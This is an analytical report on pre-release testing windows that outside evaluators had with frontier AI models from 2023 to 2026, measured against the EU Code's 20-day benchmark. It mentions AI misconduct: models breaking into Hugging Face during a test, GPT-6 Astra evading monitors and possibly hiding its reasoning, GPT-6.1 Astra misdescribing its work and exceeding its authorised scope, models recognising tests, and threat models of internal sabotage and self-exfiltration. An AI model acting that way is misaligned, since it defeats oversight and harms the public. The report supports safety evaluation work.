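A company can sign the Code at any time, and one that doesn't has to show compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its opening text, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces on an unofficial website in *Code of Practice*. The same text commits signatories to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks before putting that model on the market, so the tests that support the report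 have to come before release.

Delayed enforcement weakened the standard further. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its enforcement powers include requesting information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls. All the windows discussed here fell before enforcement began, so a developer that gave evaluators three days risked no penalty from Brussels at the time. The comparison with 20 days is still useful because the Code is the most detailed public benchmark. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models, and thought it might influence expectations worldwide.

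### When outside evaluators are optional

Appendix 3.4 covers both a developer's own test teams and outside testers. Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate time, with two exceptions.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, although the developer may disregard small gains that add no material risk. There must also be no known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that suggests a material increase in risk.

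Any model on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment. The developer only has to know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This could exempt a minor update to an existing model. Most of the models in this section would be harder to exempt because their developers presented them as more capable than their predecessors, but the developer makes the comparison itself.

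The second exception is for a developer that searches early but finds no qualified evaluator. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. This is separate from the testing period, so a developer that held such a call and then gave the chosen evaluator 20 business days would need eight weeks in all, though one call could cover several models.

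### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, planned to release a new standard at its launch event in San Diego, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. The standard was presumably AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations.

AEF-1, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems". This is narrower than the Code. A new generation such as GPT-5 clearly qualifies, but a developer could argue that an upgrade such as Claude Opus 4.6 does not.

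The two documents' agreement on a 20-day minimum is weaker support for that number than it looks. Beth Barnes of METR and others who work on outside evaluations co-wrote AEF-1, and evaluators benefit from longer windows. One document may have taken the figure from the other. Neither passage explains why the minimum is 20 days rather than 15 or 30.

### GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on Thursday 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August. That left 20 weekdays before release, counting the day METR got access. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, the 17th weekday, and described its evaluation as taking three weeks, or about 15 working days.

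GPT-5 therefore meets the standard only on the most generous count. The Code's period ends with the analysis, so 17 days is the fairer figure unless METR kept testing in the last week. According to miclchen, public information does not show whether METR had access until release.

OpenAI cannot have based this schedule on the published Code, because METR's access began the day the Code came out. OpenAI could have known of earlier drafts, though. The experts who led the drafting said in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website that they had worked on the text for nine months.

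METR also had no more time than it had with o3, which it had tested for 15 days or three weeks that spring. But it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, as well as its answers. This can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it declined to try. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI also confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results.

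Microsoft's red team spent "several weeks" testing several checkpoints of GPT-5, with more than 70 experts. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, so this was not an independent test. The Code counts an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Another team spent two weeks on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

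### The published windows

The table lists every window from this period in miclchen's compilation that has a named outside evaluator. The weekday counts include the first and last days and ignore public holidays.

| Model and release date | Tester | Published time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July to first results on 1 August | 17 (20 to the eve of release) |
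| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 22 September | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks, with first findings after 10 days | 10 (9 to the first findings) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | "A one-week window" | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
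| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | "A one-week window" | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Access from 24 January, length unpublished | 8 at most |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a version of GPT-5.1 for programming. METR got its first checkpoint of the model on 4 November 2025, more than a week before OpenAI released GPT-5.1 itself, and gave preliminary findings ten days later, on 14 November. The same process took 22 days for GPT-5. A shorter test is easier to defend here than for a new generation, because METR had examined GPT-5 that summer and could reuse much of its setup.

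Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the first Anthropic model of the period with a published access date. UK AISI got an early snapshot on a Monday, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". The dates fit both figures given by Charnock and colleagues, less than a week and one week. Their paper also gives one week for Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic's system card for that model has no dates for outside tests, so the Sonnet 4 figure is best left out of the series.

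UK AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 were probably calendar days, because eight working days from 13 November would have run until the day of release. CAISI's week included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so it may have spent as little as half of its working week testing the model this way.

The end date of a test matters as well as its length. SecureBio had six weekdays to test two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, about as long as UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.5. It first got access 21 days before the release and finished on 9 April, two weeks before it, which left OpenAI time to act on the results. UK AISI got Claude Sonnet 4.5 only seven days before launch, so Anthropic would have had a few days at most to fix any problems.

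The fairest comparison over time is between UK AISI's tests of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, since the evaluator and the developer stay the same. UK AISI's testing time went from at most five weekdays to six and then to three. Anthropic's release intervals do not explain the drop to three, because the interval grew from 56 days before Opus 4.5 to 73 days before Opus 4.6. UK AISI may have tested fewer risks or put more people on the work.

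UK AISI also knew Anthropic's safeguards from earlier work. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of how the safeguards worked and where they were weak. A count of testing days before a launch leaves out this continuing work, which would help with testing safeguards but much less with finding out what a new model can do.

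### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access, though Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo thought it would take "a significant amount of time" to develop the experiments and "decided to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage.

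This is the clearest published case of a testing window too short for a conclusion, because Apollo gave no verdict. METR also ran short of time with the o1 models in 2024, but it reported its scores with a warning that they might be too low.

The difference probably comes from what Apollo tests. A solved hacking challenge is clear evidence of ability, but a model may behave well on a deception test only because it recognises the test. Apollo had raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a low rate of deception. To address it, an evaluator has to build situations that the model will not recognise as tests, and it cannot reuse ones that a model has already recognised.

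Apollo's decision is not evidence about whether Opus 4.6 was safe. It also does not show that 20 business days would have been enough, since nobody published how long the missing experiments would have taken. Another evaluator in the same position might have published weak results with caveats, which could have been more useful to Anthropic but easier for readers to mistake for a finding that the model was safe.

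A case like this would be awkward for a developer under the Code, which requires signatories to have outsiders test for loss of control, among other risks. The exception for missing evaluators applies when a developer cannot find one, not when an evaluator runs out of time. Anthropic could point to UK AISI and CAISI, which also tested Opus 4.6, but the published testing windows are not enough to tell whether their work covered loss of control well enough.

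### What more time would add

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks mostly rely on basic prompting, public benchmarks and other existing tools. With more time, they can write tests for the particular model, build better agent scaffolds, fix faulty tests and repeat runs until the results are statistically solid.

Repeating a test makes a failure more informative. If a model fails all ten independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it fails all 50, the limit is about 6%. An evaluator with enough computing power can run the attempts in parallel, so the number of attempts depends more on budget than on time. Designing and debugging tests is harder to speed up, because each change depends on the results of the last run. This fits Apollo's case, in which new experiments were missing.

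Better access can partly make up for a short testing window. Evaluators who can see the probability a model gives each possible next word need fewer samples for a reliable estimate. Extra documents help less, because evaluators have little time to read them. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one form of access can fully replace another. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outputs alone, however much else the evaluator knows about the model.

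They propose three levels of access, matched to the Code's standards of appropriate practice. The lowest, black-box access with limited information, might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. It still requires at least 20 business days of access, and the highest level requires more than 20. None of the windows after GPT-5 meets the 20-business-day minimum.

Charnock and colleagues match the proposal's lowest level to "best practice", which the Code bases on what developers generally accept. This is a weak point, because they also report that developers usually give much less time than that level calls for. The length set at the lowest level therefore reflects what the Code recommends rather than what developers do. They also say that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code.

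They also write that no developer appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. That holds for organisations such as METR, but OpenAI's outside red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for nine or ten weeks before its launch in 2024.

The evidence for longer windows is mostly indirect. Charnock and colleagues drew on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody seems to have compared what the same evaluators find in the same model when given one week and when given four. Four weeks would very plausibly uncover more, and METR's experience with agent scaffolds supports this. It is unknown how much more, or whether most of the gain comes in the second week or the fourth.

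### A model that changes during the test

The main objection to a long testing window is that the model may change too much before release, as Charnock and colleagues concede. Anthropic's changes to Claude Opus 4 after Apollo tested it show that this can happen.

A short window that starts late does not guarantee a near-final model either. UK AISI spent its week with Sonnet 4.5 testing an early snapshot. Apollo got two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 within three days, and SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 in just over a week.

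A developer can also split a longer window between two versions of a model. Evaluators can adapt and debug their tests on an early checkpoint, then run the important ones on the version meant for release. The stages in Appendix 3.4 allow this because only the last two, running the tests and analysing the results, depend much on having a near-final model. But the developer has to supply and supervise two versions, and the evaluators have to check that their tests still work on the second.

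### Frequent releases and missing dates

Four-week testing windows would be hard to fit into the fastest release schedules. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 four weeks later, on 5 March. An evaluator that spent 20 business days testing each model would have had to start on GPT-5.4 the day GPT-5.3 Codex came out.

Developers often release models at about the same time, too. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 within 12 days. UK AISI began testing Opus 4.5 in the same week that GPT-5.1 came out. An evaluator that works with all three companies would need several teams to give each model four weeks. Earlier access would not fix this staff shortage unless developers or somebody else also paid for more evaluators.

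Most releases have no published testing window. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 16 releases between July 2025 and May 2026, by the count used earlier for top models, and miclchen found an outside testing time for only five of them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which that count leaves out, is a sixth model with a known window. miclchen's list has no entry for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview or any Gemini 3 model. Opus 4.8 may have come out too late to be included, since the newest model on the list dates from April 2026.

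People outside the company may still have tested a model that has no entry, and their testing window could have been longer or shorter than the published ones. The evidence for windows of about a week therefore comes largely from Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures about six models. The list has no comparable entry for Google after Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

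## June to December 2026: incidents, pauses and dated test reports

By the summer of 2026, some outside testers had only days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The article appeared on 24 July, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI changed its training and release plans in response.

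Axios did not name the testers or say which models they meant. The published dates support the testers if the comparison starts in 2025, since METR had three weeks with GPT-5 that summer and SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The support is weaker if the comparison starts in 2024, because METR had only six days with o1-preview that year.

Axios also reported that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer caps how much they can send through it. They reach the cap quickly and can't run large tests before the release, so the number of testing days doesn't fully show how much testing they can do.

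A later test by UK AISI gives an idea of how much this matters. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's simulated company network, Zero Energy, in all 12 attempts, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took about 15 hours, so 12 attempts would take about a day if run side by side, or about a week if run one after another. UK AISI may have had enough access to run them side by side, but a tester with a tight cap could spend a whole testing window on one test.

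Tests are also getting harder to make. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, though a median attempt cost only about $168 to run. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on unpublished software flaws. One flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Most of this work has to happen before an evaluator gets the model, and a week of access is less useful than it was if the evaluator's existing tests have become too easy.

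### Government holds on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

The US government also held up two of the summer's models. In late June, *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes post by one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cited export controls on Claude Fable and a restriction on the public release of GPT-5.6.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, so the controls probably interrupted a launch that had already happened and did not lengthen testing before release. They may have given evaluators more time with the model, but only after customers had used it.

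OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, then released GPT-5.6 Sol more widely on 9 July. A delay like this lengthens the time between evaluators getting access and the release, even if nobody planned a longer test. Evaluators benefit only if they keep their access and have staff free to use it.

Anthropic held back another model by choice. It began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February, and AI Futures Notes pointed out that the model was still not public four months later. Selected partners had used a preview since April. The wait for public release was one of the longest since GPT-4, but Anthropic's staff were using the model throughout.

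### GPT-6 Astra: four weeks at OpenAI, four days at SecureBio

On 7 August, Reuters reported, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model 27 days later, on 3 September (19 weekdays, counting the day of the warning but not the day of release). It must already have had a version of Astra to assess when it gave the warning, so it had at least 27 days to test the model.

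OpenAI used some of this time for new tests. *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component that had become public between June and August. It had the results by 1 September, when it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI also said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its safeguards.

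SecureBio had only four business days, and NPR reports that it reduced the scope of its work. According to OpenAI's system card, SecureBio still tested four versions: a pre-release checkpoint, a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous biology requests, and two configurations with safeguards.

SecureBio covered a lot of ground for so short a test, probably because it had most of its tests ready. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two sets of virology questions. When rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

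On the test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, the helpful-only version gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both criteria. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability and could not say whether it would work in practice. The result needed more study, but four days left little time for it, and a few more days might not have settled the question.

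UK AISI was more explicit about what it had missed. All four of its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning had the model answer questions instead of acting as an agent. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take people under four minutes. When told to follow a constraint on how it wrote its reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

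Both results suggest that Astra could hide its reasoning from a monitor. UK AISI needed the agentic tests to find out whether it would succeed, but could not complete them. It attributed the limited depth of its analysis to limited testing time and made no claim about how well monitoring works on Astra overall. OpenAI ran its own tests and found that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, but these tests were not an independent check.

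### When the US tests first

Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the restricted form of Fable 5.1, before it launched on 1 September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. American testers did get access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

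ITPro called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. That claim can only apply to the period since mid-2024, when the institute began testing Anthropic's models before release. The institute's documented testing time had already fallen to three weekdays for Opus 4.6, and it fell to zero for Mythos 5.1. The zero reflects a decision about who could test, so it is not evidence that Anthropic rushed.

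Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the request and got no reply before publication.

If so, the order in which testers get access matters as much as how long they have. A foreign institute that has to wait for American testers gets only the time left before launch. This could explain why UK AISI was short of time when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but there may have been other reasons. The institute's results appear in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that Mowshowitz reviewed, so it had access again by November.

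### Longer gaps or longer windows

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. It had planned to release the model in October, Reuters reported, which would have been four to eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI faulted how the model described its work to users and how well it kept to its authorised scope. Customers instead waited 75 days for an update, GPT-6.2 Astra.

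A longer gap between releases does not have to mean a longer test. It depends on where in the process the delay falls.

| What the developer stopped or postponed | When | Was there a model to test? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some frontier training, including part of Astra's | Two weeks after the July breach | Only unfinished ones |
| OpenAI: a large training run for later versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Only unfinished ones |
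| OpenAI: parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | Several weeks before 3 September | Yes |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September, then scrapped | Yes |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable systems | Briefly in autumn; it resumed without internet access | Only unfinished ones |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | From November to January at the earliest | No |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Announced by 30 November | Yes |

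Anthropic's delay to pre-training postpones its next model by at least six weeks, but testers will not have the model during those weeks. Evaluators can use the time to build tests. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Once the model exists, its testing window could still be as short as before.

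Delaying the release of a finished model can lengthen the testing window if the developer gives outside testers the extra time. SecureBio tested several OpenAI models in 2026, and its dates for three of them show when this happened. The table leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which SecureBio also tested before release.

| Model | Days since OpenAI's previous top model | SecureBio's time, in weekdays |
|---|---|---|
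| GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 49 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 56 | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | 75 | 15, from access to final report |

GPT-6 Astra came after a longer gap than GPT-5.5 did, but was tested for less time. Only GPT-6.2 Astra had both a longer gap and a longer test.

The testing window was longer partly because of a problem with the model. SecureBio's first round of tests took five weekdays, about as long as it had for the earlier models, but it found a weakness in the model's refusals that required a second round. OpenAI's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, also mentions a loss of resistance to jailbreaks that led the company to adjust how readily both new models refuse high-risk requests. If the first round had found fewer problems, SecureBio might have finished in a week or two.

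Still, OpenAI allowed enough time for the second round, which would have been impossible if SecureBio had again started in the last week. One evaluator's work on one model is not enough to show whether this was a new policy.

The gaps between Anthropic's releases also grew in the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed 48 days later, on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic kept updating its top models during the autumn, so the pause in general releases must have started after Fable 5.2. Such a pause would give evaluators more time with any model that Anthropic has already finished.

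### What the 2026 commitments promise about time

The year's best-known commitment is the accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

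Neither pledge specifies how long testing should last. An auditor could review a company's safety practices without testing any unreleased model, so a company could keep the second pledge and still give its model testers four days. The accord is also voluntary.

The agreements that give government institutes access to unreleased models are also voluntary, and not all of the work under them is pre-release testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, to learn how it worked, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two flaws that it at first thought nobody could exploit. After more analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Because CAISI did this testing after release, a count of pre-deployment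 testing days would not include it.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its employees', would change the count more. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. They could follow a model through training instead of waiting for a near-final checkpoint. There might then be no first day of access to count from, so hours of work would be a better measure.

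Outsiders might not trust the results, because a different part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to sell its AI tools to businesses. Anthropic also agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Evaluators have little power to demand more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers face short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks because they depend on the companies' goodwill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the balance of power would change only if the law required outside evaluations and specified how extensive they should be. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties.

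### Is release the right end point?

All of the testing times so far end on the day customers get the model. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this is too late for some of the most serious risks. Testing before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices, because most of the danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model could harm the public while the company keeps it to itself. METR listed three ways this could happen:

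- Thieves could steal the model and misuse it.
- Employees could misuse it.
- The model itself, working as an agent inside the company, could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end public access or internal use, but a trained model can be stolen even if nobody is using it. METR wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and, at the least, to test for dangerous capabilities before staff use it widely. It also asked for better security and more openness about unreleased models.

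Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, went further after the breach in July 2026. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" and that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. METR's warning had been mostly a prediction when it was published, but by the time Hobbhahn wrote, a model had caused harm during testing.

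Developers have partly accepted this. OpenAI, for example, required GPT-6.2 Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz quotes a risk from its system card that does not depend on customers, in which a model corrupts research that later decisions rely on, for instance by altering test results or producing unsuitable training data. If human reviewers miss the changes, later models could be less safe.

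Out of the same concern, AI Futures Notes tentatively advised against delaying public releases unless the company also slows development and internal use. It argued that when a company uses a new model internally to help build a more capable one, a model with bad goals can pass them on to its successor. Testing the successor just before its public release would come too late, because the company would already have relied on the earlier model for the work that mattered. Delaying only the public release also lets the company's internal models get further ahead of anything outsiders can study or prepare for.

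The author sees Mythos's months without a public release as a growing gap, and thinks it would have been best to release the model soon after training. This reverses the usual reading of testing times. Someone who worries mostly about misuse by customers would see the same months as caution.

The disagreement is largely over which danger is greater. The author thinks delay probably reduces misuse in the short term but is less sure about later years, when public use would have helped defenders prepare. The author also concedes that a public release helps competitors with their own AI research, and that this may be its biggest drawback.

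In an essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which he said it might extend. He argued that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work immediately on the next generation.

Anthropic's rule covers only research on better models, not other work by staff, so it is narrower than a ban on internal deployment. Evaluators could use the wait for testing, although the rule doesn't set it aside for that. Fourteen days contain ten weekdays, half of the 20 business days in the EU Code. Sixty days contain more than 40 weekdays, which would leave room for a full evaluation, a fix and a retest.

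Measuring testing time up to first internal use would also give very different numbers. An evaluator who got Mythos on 1 April would have had it before any public release but five weeks after internal use began.

### Why the release date still matters

In the notes to its 2025 post, METR called pre-deployment testing "likely a necessary measure", though not a sufficient one. It agreed that testing can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for hacking or for help with weapons of mass destruction, but complained that other measures got too little attention.

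Release expands the group of people who could misuse a model from a company's staff and partners to potentially millions of customers. Tests of refusals and classifiers mostly concern misuse by those customers, so the time before they get access is the right measure for those tests. For example, SecureBio's retest of GPT-6.2 Astra confirmed a repair to the version that customers were about to get.

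SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model publicly. The report must cover their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will add similar requirements at the start of 2027, according to AI Futures Notes. These reports could become a regular source of testing dates, though the requirements AI Futures Notes lists do not include a minimum length of testing.

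Release dates are also easier to find than the first day of internal use, which usually only the company knows. "Internal use" can mean anything from use by a few researchers to use by the whole staff. Outsiders can check the dates of even staged launches, such as those of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

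## Comparing developers and the gaps in the record

Developers and evaluators have published 19 outside testing times precise enough to compare. They cover 14 releases, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The table below uses two measures. The access-to-release lead is in calendar days. Working time is in weekdays, including the first and last day and ignoring public holidays. Where an evaluator gave only access dates, the table uses the access window as working time. A stated week counts as five weekdays.

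Most figures up to April 2026 come from quotations in miclchen's list. The last column names the source document for each figure, and a dash means no figure is available.

| Model | Developer | Release | Evaluator | Lead, calendar days | Working time, weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | Outside red-teamers | 195 to 225 at most | – | System card |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | 64 to 73 | – | System card |
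| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 15 | 9 | METR's report |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 9 | 5 | METR's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | METR | – | 5 | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 Feb 2025 | METR | – | 5 | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | METR | – | 15 | METR's report |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | METR | 28 | 15 | METR's report |
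| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 Sep 2025 | UK AISI | 7 | 5 at most | System card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 Sep 2025 | Apollo Research | – | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues, citing the card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 19 Nov 2025 | METR | 15 | 10 | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 11 | 6 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 Nov 2025 | CAISI | – | 5 | System card |
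| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 Feb 2026 | CAISI | – | 5 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 | – | System card |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 21 | 6 | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 Sep 2026 | SecureBio | – | 4 | SecureBio, via NPR |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 Nov 2026 | SecureBio | 22 | 15 at most | SecureBio's report |

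METR's two windows from 2024 are each one weekday longer here than in the earlier table, which left out the first day. The 15 weekdays for o3 are based on METR's figure of "three weeks". If OpenAI's figure of 15 days meant calendar days, the window would be 10 or 11 weekdays. The table leaves out Microsoft's work on GPT-5 because Microsoft is not independent of OpenAI. It also leaves out a two-week prompt injection test by a team not identified in miclchen's list.

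### Yearly medians

The next table gives the median for each year, with the number of entries in brackets.

| Entries included | Lead 2023 | Lead 2024 | Lead 2025 | Lead 2026 | Working time 2024 | Working time 2025 | Working time 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 195 to 225 (1) | 15 (3) | 13 (4) | 21 (3) | 7 (2) | 5 (9) | 5 (5) |
| Without GPT-4 | none | 15 (3) | 13 (4) | 21 (3) | 7 (2) | 5 (9) | 5 (5) |
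| METR only | none | 12 (2) | 21.5 (2) | none | 7 (2) | 10 (5) | none |
| OpenAI only | 195 to 225 (1) | 15 (3) | 21.5 (2) | 21.5 (2) | 7 (2) | 12.5 (4) | 6 (3) |
| Anthropic only | none | none | 9 (2) | 12 (1) | none | 5 (5) | 4 (2) |

The lead falls steeply only because of GPT-4. Without it, the median goes from 15 days to 13 and then to 21. GPT-4's figure is the least comparable in the table because it is only an upper limit on how long any one tester had access.

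Working time stayed close to one working week throughout. All 16 figures are below the 20 business days in the EU Code, and the three longest, for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are 15 each.

The overall median working time fell slightly between 2024 and 2025 because UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research entered the record in 2025, each with about a week. METR is the only evaluator with a working time for 2024, and its median rose from 7 weekdays that year to 10 in 2025.

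METR has no later entries in the table, though it did not stop testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment, from 16 February to 16 March, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window contains 21 weekdays, but it covered four companies and was not tied to a release, so it has no access-to-release lead.

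A few more cases could change these medians substantially. Adding four windows of ten weekdays each would raise the 2026 median working time from 5 weekdays to 10. Four such windows could easily exist, because OpenAI and Anthropic made ten other top-model releases that year that are missing from the table. Counting the known cases of no access as zeros would instead lower the median lead. Zeros for METR and Apollo Research with GPT-4o cut it from 15 days to 9 in 2024, and a zero for UK AISI with Claude Mythos 5.1 cuts it from 21 days to 16.5 in 2026.

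The other intervals have too few entries for a yearly median. Rough figures for the time from the end of training to release exist for only two models, GPT-4 and the first Claude, both released in March 2023. The time from when an outside evaluator received the final configuration to release is available only for GPT-6.2 Astra, and it was 11 days.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI accounts for 11 of the 19 entries and Anthropic for the other 8. Each has seven working times since the start of 2025, with a median of ten weekdays for OpenAI and five for Anthropic.

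The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic mostly come from different evaluators, so they don't establish that OpenAI gives evaluators twice as long. OpenAI's seven figures come from METR and SecureBio, while five of Anthropic's seven come from UK AISI and CAISI. METR is the only evaluator with a published working time for both companies. In February 2025 it had about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a week with GPT-4.5. It got longer with OpenAI's later models, but there is no later Anthropic figure for comparison.

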